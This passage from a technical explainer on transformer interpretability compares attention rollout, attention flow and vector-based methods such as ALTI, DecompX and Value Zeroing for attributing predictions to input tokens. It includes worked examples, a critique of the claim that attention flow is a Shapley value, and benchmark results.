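$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The correction for the residual connection turns them into

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.15 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}.$$

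We want to score the tokens for the final hidden state at position 1. Each token can reach it by two paths, one through each position in the middle. Rollout gives token 1 a score of 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.5825, and token 2 a score of 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.4175. For flow, we take the smaller capacity on each path and add the two, which gives token 1 a score of 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 and token 2 a score of 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45.

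| Score for position 1 | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product of $W_2$ and $W_1$, no residual connection | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Attention rollout | 0.5825 | 0.4175 |
| Attention flow, each token separately | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Raw attention does not show that position 1 drew mostly on token 2 in the first layer. The two flow scores sum to 1.10, although the pipes into position 1 have a total capacity of only 1, because each score is calculated as if the other token sent nothing through them. Computing both flows together would keep their sum within that capacity, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) point out in *Generalized Attention Flow* that the flow can then be divided between the tokens in more than one way. The next section discusses what this means for the claim that flow is a Shapley value.

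The second row of the table shows how much the scores depend on the factor 0.5. If attention receives the weight $\lambda$ and the residual connection $1 - \lambda$, rollout gives token 1 a score of $1 - 0.9\lambda + 0.13\lambda^2$. Token 1 scores highest when $\lambda$ is below about 0.61, and token 2 scores highest above that. Rollout sets $\lambda$ to 0.5 for every layer of every model, without measuring it.

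### The original evidence

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer with six layers and eight heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", it should rely on "key" and not on "cabinets". The model had no causal mask, predicted from a special classification token, and was right 96% of the time. They judged attention scores against blank-out, a form of leave-one-out that replaces one token at a time with an "unknown" token and records the change in the probability of the correct answer. They computed the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores over 2,000 test sentences.

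In the last layer, the average correlation with blank-out was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations with input gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61. Tracing attention back to the input therefore clearly improved on raw attention from the last layer. But raw attention from layer 1, which still acts on the tokens' own embeddings, had a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out, almost as high as rollout and flow through all six layers. In this model, tracing mostly recovered information that was already in the first layer's weights.

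The results were much less favourable in a second test, which used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On 100 examples, the last-layer correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The standard deviations were about 0.2, so the differences between the methods are negligible, and all three correlations are too weak to be useful.

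### What the attention graph leaves out

Rollout and flow use nothing but attention weights and the assumed residual share. They ignore several things that affect a model's output:

- **Value vectors.** A large weight on a position with a value vector near zero adds almost nothing.
- **Signs.** Attention can move an output up or down, but both methods only produce scores of zero or more. A token that made the answer less likely can still rank first.
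- **Feed-forward layers.** These can amplify, cancel or transform what attention brought in.
- **Differences between heads.** Averaging treats a head that determines the answer like one that contributes nothing to it.
- **The chosen output.** The scores for a position are the same whether we ask why the model preferred "are" to "is" or why it preferred "are" to "Paris". *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* makes a similar point: attention-based methods describe routing inside the model and do not measure a token's influence on the prediction.

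*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which averaging over heads matters. A sentiment classifier gave "John is a good killer." a less than 1% probability of being positive. Replacing the full stop with a smiling emoji raised the probability to 59%. With heads averaged, attention flow still gave "killer" the highest score among the ordinary tokens, although the emoji had changed the answer. Metzger and colleagues then computed the flow for each head separately and found heads that sent all of it to the emoji.

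Studying a single head in an upper layer is difficult because all the heads in lower layers have contributed to its input vectors. Abnar and Zuidema suggest keeping that head separate in its own layer and combining the heads in all layers below.

### Why early tokens win in decoder-only models

The original experiments used models without a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both scores would be biased towards the first tokens in a decoder, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The bias appears even when each position divides its attention equally among the positions it can attend to. With three tokens and two layers, the plain product of the attention matrices gives the tokens scores of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 for the last position. With the residual correction, the scores are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. The correction raises the last token's score, but the first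 token still scores higher than the second.

The cause is the number of paths. The first token can reach the final position through every position in between, whereas the last token can only stay where it is. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, count the paths from position $s$ to position $t$ through $L$ layers as

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t - s + L - 1}{L - 1}.$$

In a model with 28 layers, 28 paths connect the final position to the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ connect it to a token 100 positions back. If every edge had the same weight $c$, rollout would equal $c^L N(s,t)$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $N(s,t)$ is the number of paths between positions $s$ and $t$. Flow would equal $c(t - s + 1)$, so both would be higher for tokens further from the end. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves a related result for attention without residual connections: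 as layers are added, the context of every position converges exponentially towards the first token.

For flow, the bias can be even more rigid. In the last layer, the final position $t$ takes in at most $A_L(t,j)$ from position $j$, and token $s$ can only have reached positions from $s$ onwards. The flow from token $s$ therefore cannot exceed

$$\sum_{j=s}^{t} A_L(t,j).$$

Moving $s$ earlier only adds terms to this sum. Jin and colleagues found that the flow equalled the limit exactly in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. When the two are equal, an earlier token always scores at least as high as a later one, whatever the words are.

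Metzger and colleagues propose a normalisation and require that it give every token the score $c$ if all attention weights equal $c$. For token $m$ and a prediction at position $n$, the unnormalised flow in this case is $c(n - m)$, so dividing by $n - m$ would meet the requirement. The divisor printed in their paper is $1 + (O - (n - m)) - m$, where $O$ is the number of tokens. This simplifies to $1 + O - n$, which is the same for every token $m$ and so cannot change the tokens' ranking. They also report that the first token contributed most to the flow in GPT-2 and in a dialogue model, regardless of the input, and suggest that short Reddit conversations in the dialogue model's training data might make this focus useful. The counting of paths, together with the heavy attention that these models do place on the first token, offers a simpler explanation.

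Dividing by $n - m$ would not fully fix flow either. Where flow equals the sum above, dividing gives the average last-layer weight of all positions from the token to the end, from which we can still learn little about the token itself.

Rollout's bias depends partly on the fixed residual share. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured the share instead. If $x$ is the old hidden state and $s$ is what attention adds, they set

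$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert x + s\rVert + \lVert s\rVert - \lVert x\rVert}{2\,\lVert x + s\rVert}.$$

When $s$ is a tenth as long as $x$ and at right angles to it, $\lambda$ is about 0.05, far below the usual 0.5. The tests covered ten decoder models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and compared the average rollout score at each position with the average gradient there. The distance between the two profiles is how far the scores must move, on average, to turn one into the other, as a share of the prompt's length. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, this distance averaged 0.62 when rollout ignored the residual connection, 0.60 when $\lambda$ was fixed at 0.5, and 0.09 when $\lambda$ was measured.

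The measured gradients were often U-shaped, with more influence at the beginning and end of a prompt than in the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues explain that the causal mask increases the influence of early tokens, while residual connections and position encodings that give more weight to nearby tokens increase the influence of late ones. Early tokens therefore do have some extra influence in these models, and a normalisation that removed it entirely would also be wrong. However, their profiles average over many texts, so a good match does not mean that rollout finds the important word in a particular prompt.

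### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared the methods on five datasets, using classifiers without a causal mask. They masked between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger fall means the method found tokens that mattered more to the prediction.

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
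|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Attention rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Attention flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
| Flow with attention × gradient | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Rollout beat raw attention on only one dataset, so its advantage in the verb-number task did not carry over. Flow beat raw attention on four datasets, but integrated gradients beat flow on all five. The last row shows Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's method, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient before computing a flow. The gradient makes the scores depend on the chosen output, which ordinary flow ignores. This method performed best of the five methods on every dataset.

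In decoder-only models, raw attention is a weak but somewhat useful score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested last-layer attention in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, keeping the same expected number of words for every method. When they kept mainly high-scoring words, attention preserved the output better than random scores did, averaging 0.493 against 0.427 for one model and 0.461 against 0.365 for the other. When they removed high-scoring words, attention did about as well as chance (0.768 against 0.779, and 0.507 against 0.499). They did not test rollout or flow. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which includes rollout among its baselines, reports negative scores for attention-based and gradient-based methods on a test of picking out relevant tokens among distractors.

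Jin and colleagues provide the most direct test of rollout and flow in recent decoders. They used three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and 576 prompts whose answer was a letter or word in the prompt. In the simplest task, the prompt lists records such as "river: M" and asks for the letter that belongs to one key. In each prompt, they replaced 12 tokens one at a time, twice each, with random tokens of the same kind and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation between these changes and each score.

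| Task | Prompts | Rollout | Flow | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one record | 283 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Combine two records | 34 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| Recall the first of two values | 131 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| Questions on Wikipedia paragraphs | 128 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest. It took about 73 seconds per Wikipedia prompt, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for rollout. Jin and colleagues tested only the standard versions, which don't correct for position. They note that other work found an agreement of about 0.5 between rollout and patching, so the results for rollout vary with the setting.

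RIFT, their own method, uses the same corrected attention matrices but scores each token by its single shortest path. An edge with weight $A$ has length $1/A$, and the score is 1 divided by the path's total length. In the two-token example, the shortest path from token 1 has length 1/0.6 + 1/0.95 ≈ 2.72, which gives a score of 0.37, and token 2 scores 0.28. One low-weight edge makes a whole path long, and only the shortest path counts, so an early token gains nothing from having billions of weak paths. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the answer word first among the 12 tokens in 115 of 128 prompts. Its correlation with the effect of a single replacement was 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77% to 96% of the agreement between two different replacements of the same token. The correlations in the table use the average of two replacements, which is less noisy. Jin and colleagues roughly estimate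 that a score could reach 0.86 to 0.91 against that average, so RIFT could still improve.

These results show that attention weights in current models contain information about which tokens matter, and that rollout and flow lose much of it by adding up paths. But the tasks suit attention unusually well, because the model only has to find an answer in a prompt of at most 307 tokens and copy it. Much of RIFT's success in the lookup tasks comes from separating the relevant records from the rest. Among the remaining tokens, its correlation with the measured effects was only 0.19 to 0.33. For the token that holds the answer, the best path in 94% to 100% of prompts stayed at the token's own position until one layer carried it directly to the final position. These prompts therefore barely test whether a score can follow information through several intermediate positions, the problem rollout and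 flow were meant to solve.

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) nevertheless extends the idea to longer reasoning. Its method, FlowTracer, builds a flow graph from attention weights to find the reasoning tokens that lead to an answer, and uses the result to assign credit during reinforcement learning. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), FlowTracer also reweights the edges by how well they can reach the answer, so unlike ordinary attention flow it takes the target into account. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* does not claim that attention fully explains a model's reasoning, and warns that very long contexts may make the attention graph noisier.

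## Is attention flow a Shapley value?

Attention flow can be described as a Shapley value, but this gives it no theoretical advantage over other attention-based scores. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argued that attention flow is a Shapley value under certain conditions, while raw attention, rollout and leave-one-out cannot be Shapley values except in degenerate cases. Their proof for attention flow overlooks that flows from different tokens share the same limited capacity. The proof can be repaired, but the same reasoning would turn any list of numbers into Shapley values.

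Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted this guarantee for several reasons. The dummy axiom ensures that a token with no effect scores 0. Shapley values are also unique for a given input and value function, whereas critics of attention had found that different attention weights could produce equivalent predictions. An analyst can also score a whole phrase as one unit, which is safer than adding up the scores of words whose effects depend on each other. The last reason was speed. Even estimating Shapley values takes a lot of computation. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that a common sampling method needed more than 100,000 samples to converge for image models. A maximum-flow algorithm is much faster. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore encouraged researchers to report attention flow alongside more traditional scores such as gradients.

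### The case against raw attention, rollout and leave-one-out

The paper uses terms from game theory. The players are whatever receives a score, a coalition is a set of players, and the value function $v$ gives each coalition's payoff.

The proof for raw attention starts from the requirement that Shapley values add up to the total payoff. For attention weights to meet this requirement, the payoff must be the sum of the weights, and a player's value must be the total attention it receives. But the weights each position assigns sum to 1, so a position that joins a coalition always adds 1 to the payoff, and its Shapley value is 1 however much attention it receives. In the last layer of the two-token example from the previous section, position 1 receives 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 and position 2 receives 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, yet both would have a Shapley value of 1. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that a simple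 extension of this argument shows that rollout is not a Shapley value either.

For leave-one-out, they split the Shapley value into two parts. In one out of every $n$ orders, token $i$ comes last, and what it adds there is its leave-one-out score:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\text{LOO}_i + \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders where } i \text{ is not last}} \bigl(\text{what } i \text{ adds}\bigr).$$

They conclude that the leave-one-out score and the Shapley value differ whenever the second part is not zero. In the example of "Paris" and the tower, the leave-one-out scores are 0 and the Shapley values are 1/2.

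Neither result is as general as the paper claims. The second part of the formula can supply exactly what the first part lacks. In the copying model of the first section, token A adds 1 whether it comes first or last, so its leave-one-out score and its Shapley value are both 1. The two scores agree whenever a token's contribution does not depend on the other tokens, even if the token is relevant.

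The proof about raw attention assumes that when a player leaves, the attention it received passes to the remaining players. If we instead keep the weights fixed and define a coalition's payoff as the attention its members received in the full model, the payoffs are 1.2 for position 1, 0.8 for position 2 and 2 for both. The Shapley values are then 1.2 and 0.8, the same as the attention each position received. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof for attention flow relies on keeping the calculation fixed in this way.

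### The proof for attention flow

The players must all come from one layer, for example the input tokens. The payoff $v(S)$ is the flow that gets through the network when only the players in $S$ may pass it on. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky run the maximum-flow algorithm once, on the whole network, and note how much leaves each player. Players in the same layer have no pipes between them, so they argue that blocking one player removes its own outflow and leaves the others' unchanged. Player $i$ therefore adds the same amount to every coalition:

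$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = f_{\text{out}}(i) \quad \text{for every } S \text{ without } i.$$

A player's contribution always equals its outflow, so its average contribution, which is the Shapley value, does too. The argument fails if the players come from different layers, because blocking one in a lower layer changes what reaches those above it. The scores would also count the same flow more than once, so they would no longer add up to the total.

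### Tokens compete for capacity further on

Metzger and colleagues objected that two players can affect each other without a pipe between them. In their counterexample, two tokens each feed a third node through a pipe of capacity 0.5, but that node can pass on only 0.5, so both tokens together deliver no more than either one alone. Whichever token joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. But a single run of the algorithm may send 0.5 through one token and 0 through the other, which is also a maximum flow. Metzger and colleagues conclude that the 2021 construction may violate the symmetry axiom, since the two tokens are interchangeable.

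The two-token example has the same problem. Token 1 alone can send 0.65 to the final position and token 2 alone can send 0.45, but together they can send only 1.0. Token 1 adds 0.65 if it comes first and 1.0 − 0.45 = 0.55 if it comes second, for an average of 0.60. Token 2 adds 0.45 or 0.35, for an average of 0.40.

| | Metzger and colleagues' case | Two-token example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow, token 1 alone | 0.5 | 0.65 |
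| Maximum flow, token 2 alone | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Maximum flow, both together | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Shapley values of this game | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Separate run for each token | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.65 and 0.45 |
| One joint run | anything from 0.5 and 0 to 0 and 0.5 | anything from 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.55 and 0.45 |

The Shapley value divides each coalition's surplus or shortfall equally among its members, a result that *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) attributes to Harsanyi. Using this result gives the same numbers faster. In the two-token example, the pair falls short of the sum of the separate flows by 0.10, so each token loses 0.05. In Metzger and colleagues' case, the shortfall is 0.5, so each token loses 0.25.

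The 2021 proof switches between two definitions of the payoff $v(S)$. Under the first, $v(S)$ is the largest flow that the players in $S$ could send by themselves, but then the tokens compete and the proof fails. The proof works if $v(S)$ is instead the part of one fixed flow that passed through $S$, but the scores then depend on which maximum flow the algorithm returned. Rollout's scores in the two-token example, 0.5825 and 0.4175, add up to 1 and don't exceed any pipe's capacity, so they describe a maximum flow. Rollout would therefore also be a Shapley value under the second definition, although the paper says it cannot be.

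The first definition also removes the computational advantage, since the exact calculation needs a maximum flow for every subset of tokens. It undermines one of the paper's suggested applications too. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that if a token has flow in layer $k-1$ but none in layer $k$, the model had extracted all the token's information about the label before layer $k$. This inference fails because a token can get 0 from a joint run even though it could have supplied the entire flow, as in Metzger and colleagues' case. Also, the players above the input are hidden states, so we can't infer from zero flow at one position whether other positions hold copies of the word's information.

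### Any set of scores is the Shapley value of its own sum

Metzger and colleagues repair the result by changing the payoff. They compute a separate maximum flow $F_i$ for every token, as attention flow normally does, and define the payoff of a coalition as the sum of its members' flows:

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} F_i.$$

Token $i$ now adds $F_i$ to every coalition by definition, so its Shapley value is $F_i$. The total payoff in the two-token example becomes 1.10, which is more than the network can carry at once. The scores satisfy the efficiency axiom because the new payoff counts the shared capacity twice.

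Metzger and colleagues themselves call this correspondence trivial, because the proof uses nothing about attention or flow. It would work with any other number in place of $F_i$. For the prompt "The capital of France is", we could define a coalition's payoff as the number of letters in its words. The Shapley values are then 3, 7, 2, 6 and 2. They add up to the total of 20, "of" and "is" receive equal scores, and the other axioms hold too. These scores rank "capital" above "France", but they don't explain why a model answers "Paris".

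The axioms determine how to divide a payoff once someone has chosen it, but they don't guarantee that the payoff is related to the model's decision. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) traces this limit to one of Shapley's own axioms, which requires the value to depend only on $v$ and not on the structure that produced it. An analyst who uses Shapley values as evidence about an output therefore needs a separate reason to believe that $v$ tracks that output. A later section discusses payoffs that come from the model's own output when some of the input is missing.

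Total attention flow is a poor substitute. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that it does not measure whether a prediction is correct, but they say it reflects the model's confidence. It cannot reflect confidence when the flow goes into a single final position, as in the two-token example. The pipes into that position have a total capacity of 1, and we know from rollout that the network can always fill them. The total is therefore 1 for every prompt, whether the model gives its answer a probability of 51% or 99%.

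Shapley values also lose much of their usefulness when the payoff is a plain sum. Covert and colleagues point out that attention flow treats each input's influence as additive and so cannot represent interactions. For example, an additive payoff cannot represent that "Paris" and the tower are each enough for the answer "France", because the worth of the pair would have to be the sum of their separate worths. Scoring a phrase as one player adds no information either, because its score is always the sum of its tokens' scores.

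Metzger and colleagues support their case with an experiment as well as the theorem. They trained a transformer to find truth values that make a logical formula true, and gave it "b or (a and not a)". Only b matters, because the part in brackets is always false. Attention flow gave that part much less weight than b, whichever came first. This is some evidence that the scores can be informative, though it comes from a single formula in two orders. The emoji example in the previous section suggests otherwise.

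Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, still repeat the 2021 claim when they review earlier work. But for their own method, they state that Shapley values of an attention-based payoff describe the model only as well as the payoff does. Their first payoff multiplies the attention each token in a coalition receives from the classification token by a gradient, then adds up the products. Each token's Shapley value is therefore its own product, so the game-theoretic step doesn't change the scores.

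### Choosing one flow among many

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht raised a different objection to the 2021 proof. A network can have many maximum flows, but Shapley values are unique, so they argue that the outflows of an arbitrary maximum flow cannot be Shapley values. To show that this matters in practice, they built each network twice, the second time with all the pipes reversed. The size of the maximum flow was the same in both versions, but its route differed for every combination of prompt length and number of layers they tried. The token scores also differed.

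Their method, Generalized Attention Flow, selects a single flow by adding a penalty to the optimisation:

$$-\mu \sum_e \bigl(\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\bigr).$$

Here $f_e$ is the flow through pipe $e$, $u_e$ is the pipe's capacity, and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as a pipe becomes empty or full, which pushes the solution away from both. It is also strictly convex, so only one flow minimises the total. In Metzger and colleagues' case, the two tokens are interchangeable, and a small $\mu$ would give each close to 0.25. That agrees with the Shapley values of the game in which tokens compete, but the two methods do not agree in general. In the two-token example, token 1 would get slightly less than 0.6.

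Azarkhalili and Libbrecht nevertheless prove that their scores are Shapley values. They define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' outflows in the one selected flow, and they reuse the argument that blocking one player leaves the others unaffected. The penalty makes the scores unique, which is useful because an analyst gets the same result from the same network every time. But the payoff is again a sum of fixed numbers, so the theorem is as trivial as the one for separate flows.

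The experiments illustrate how little the theorem guarantees. It covers all three versions that Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested, which use attention weights, their gradients, or the product of the two as pipe capacities. In the masking test from the previous section, attention weights scored 0.313 on IMDB film reviews, gradients 0.491, and the product 0.498. All three versions use the penalty, so the improvement came from the capacities. For the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", the version with attention weights spread its scores almost evenly, while the other two highlighted "cute" and "smart". On Yelp reviews, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation beat the best of the three, 0.443 to 0.429.

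In a later paper, *PR-XAI*, Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026) replaced maximum flow with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, and wrote that researchers had yet to establish which graph algorithm works best for attention. They support the method with results on convergence and stability and with masking tests. They did not compare it with Generalized Attention Flow, but the two papers report identical scores for the baselines they share, so their results can reasonably be compared. When both methods use attention multiplied by gradients, PageRank is slightly ahead on Yelp, Amazon and AG News, slightly behind on SST2, and far behind on IMDB (0.380 against 0.498).

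## Does following the vectors give better scores than following attention?

In tests on BERT and similar classifiers, methods that followed vectors through the layers gave much better token scores than methods that followed attention weights. This advantage may not carry over to current text-generating models. In a 2026 comparison on Llama 3.1, plain attention weights did better than a vector method on all three datasets. Most vector methods also treat the attention weights as fixed, so they can't credit a token for making the model attend to another token.

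### Splitting a hidden state by source token

Computing the attention weights is nonlinear, but averaging the value vectors is linear. If we hold the weights at the values they took on a given prompt, the head's output is a sum of one vector per position.

This lets us divide every hidden state among the input tokens. Let $h_{j \leftarrow k}^{\ell-1}$ be the part of the hidden state at position $j$ that comes from token $k$, so that the parts add up to $h_j^{\ell-1}$. Before the first layer, the whole vector at position $j$ comes from token $j$. If $M_r$ is the product $W_V W_O$ for head $r$, the attention step produces the parts

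$$h_{i \leftarrow k}^{\text{att}} = h_{i \leftarrow k}^{\ell-1} + \sum_r \sum_j a_{ij}^{r}\, h_{j \leftarrow k}^{\ell-1} M_r .$$

The first term is what the residual connection carries over. The second collects token $k$'s part from every position the heads attend to. In the copying model of the first section, this rule splits the hidden state at position 2 into $(x_B, 0)$ from token B and $(0, x_A)$ from token A. The output is the second coordinate, so A receives the credit even though its copy is stored at B's position.

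Normalisation, which rescales hidden states inside each layer, is easy to handle. Its only nonlinear step is dividing by the spread of the vector's coordinates, and that step becomes linear if we hold the divisor at its observed value. The model's biases, which are learned constants, don't come from any token, so a method has to leave them out or distribute them among the tokens by some rule.

The exact split breaks down at the feed-forward step. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 3 from token A and −2 from token B. Its input is 1, so its output is also 1. If we apply ReLU to the two parts separately, we get 3 and 0, which add up to 3. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) solves this by replacing the function with a straight line from the origin through the point given by the unit's actual input and output. The slope is the output divided by the input. Here the slope is 1, so the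 parts are 3 and −2, which add up to the correct output.

Under this rule, the parts always add up to the unit's output, but they don't always match the effect of removing a token. If A sends 2 and B sends −3, the unit's input is −1 and its output is 0. The slope is then 0, so both tokens get 0, although removing B would raise the output to 2.

The choice of line used to approximate the activation function also matters. Suppose the function squares positive inputs and two tokens contribute 2 and 1, giving an output of 9. The line from the origin has a slope of 3 and credits the tokens with 6 and 3. The tangent has a slope of 6 and credits them with 12 and 6, leaving a constant of −9 that belongs to neither. Removing only the first token would lower the output by 8, and removing only the second would lower it by 5. Both lines give splits that add up to exactly 9 once the tangent's constant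 is included, so an exact sum is not enough to show that a decomposition is right.

### Replacing weights with vector lengths

The simplest way to use the vectors is to measure their lengths. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) replaced the attention weight $a_{ij}$ with the length of the vector that the head adds, $\lVert a_{ij}u_jW_O \rVert$. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 then contributes 0.09, less than the 0.2 from a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. This matters because models often place large weights on frequent tokens whose value vectors are short.

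The group's next paper, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), added the residual connection and normalisation. It compared the length of what a position receives from other positions with the length of what it keeps:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from position } i \rVert}.$$

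In BERT-like models, this ratio was well below the 0.5 that attention rollout assumes. These models may still mix a lot overall, because the part that a position keeps already contains context from the layers below. If each layer replaced 20% of a hidden state with material from other positions and none of the original returned, only about 7% of the original would remain after 12 layers. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) object to the ratio for this reason in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*.

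Length also ignores direction. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (4, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5). The second and third cancel, so the result is (4, 0), but they are longer than the first and would rank above it. Ferrando and colleagues proposed ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which scores each vector by how close it lies to the result. If $y_i$ is the result at position $i$ and $T_{ij}$ is the vector from position $j$, the score before normalisation is

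$$\max\bigl(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij} \rVert_1\bigr),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. In the example, the first token scores 4 and the other two score 0. The choice of $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ limits the influence of a few coordinates that take unusually large values in these models. The zeros have a cost, however, because removing only one of the two cancelling tokens would change the result a great deal.

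ALTI combines layers by rollout, using these scores instead of attention weights. Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured the average fall in the probability of BERT's prediction. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, the fall was 0.317 for ALTI, 0.223 for integrated gradients and 0.074 for attention rollout. On the longer IMDB reviews, it was 0.308, 0.214 and 0.090. Most of the gain over earlier vector methods came from using distance instead of length. When both used Euclidean norms and the same method of combining layers, the fall on SST-2 was 0.300 with distance and 0.134 with length.

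### Carrying the vectors through every layer

Rollout needs a single number for each pair of positions, so ALTI still discards the vectors after every layer. This can send credit to the wrong token. Suppose that after layer 1 a hidden state is the sum of (0, 5) from token A and (1, 0) from token B, and that layer 2 reads only the first coordinate. Measured by vector length, A supplied five-sixths of the hidden state, so a method that multiplies these shares across layers gives A most of the credit. If we carry the vectors into layer 2 instead, A's part disappears and B gets all the credit.

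DecompX carries the vectors in this way. It also includes the feed-forward steps, distributes the biases and continues through the classification head, the small network that turns BERT's last hidden state into a score for each class. Each token therefore receives a signed score for each class, and these scores add up to the model's output for that class. GlobEnc, which the same group published in 2022, used vector lengths and rollout, and it left out the feed-forward steps and the classification head.

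Modarressi and colleagues compared the methods on four classification datasets with BERT. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with BERT's mask token and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward steps | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
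| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX scored best on every dataset, usually by a wide margin. When BERT saw only the top 10% of tokens by DecompX score, its accuracy on SST-2 fell by 2.64 percentage points from 92.89%. It fell by 7.34 points with the next-best vector method and by 15.6 with the best gradient method. Removing the classification head from the analysis hurt DecompX more than removing the feed-forward steps or the biases. Part of its lead therefore comes from explaining the chosen output, which ALTI and GlobEnc do not do. But DecompX could still beat GlobEnc without the feed-forward steps and biases, so following the vectors also helped.

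Better scores on BERT don't necessarily help with other tasks. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) used GlobEnc and DecompX scores from a BERT model to shorten prompts for larger models. Given half the tokens, Llama-3 8B classified 92.1% of texts correctly with GlobEnc and 86.8% with DecompX, but it solved 14.6% of reasoning problems with GlobEnc and 26.5% with DecompX. The scores describe what mattered to BERT, so the experiment tests whether they help with compression, not whether they explain Llama's answers.

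### Removing a token's vectors

Value Zeroing, the method that Mohebbi and colleagues proposed, avoids having to split the feed-forward step. To find out how much position $i$ draws on position $j$ in one layer, it sets the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head, runs the rest of the layer and measures how far the new hidden state at $i$ has turned from the original:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\bigl(\tilde h_i^{\,\neg j},\, \tilde h_i\bigr).$$

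The layer applies its actual nonlinearity to the altered vector, so no linear approximation is needed. The queries, keys and attention weights stay the same.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which a single word determines the correct form of another, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". They combined the scores across layers by rollout and compared the results with the change in BERT's output when one token was blanked out. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 for a version trained further on the task, compared with 0.17 and 0.19 for ALTI and −0.10 and −0.07 for raw attention. Value Zeroing beat the other methods, but even its best correlation is weak. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the use of rollout and also consider the evaluation naive.

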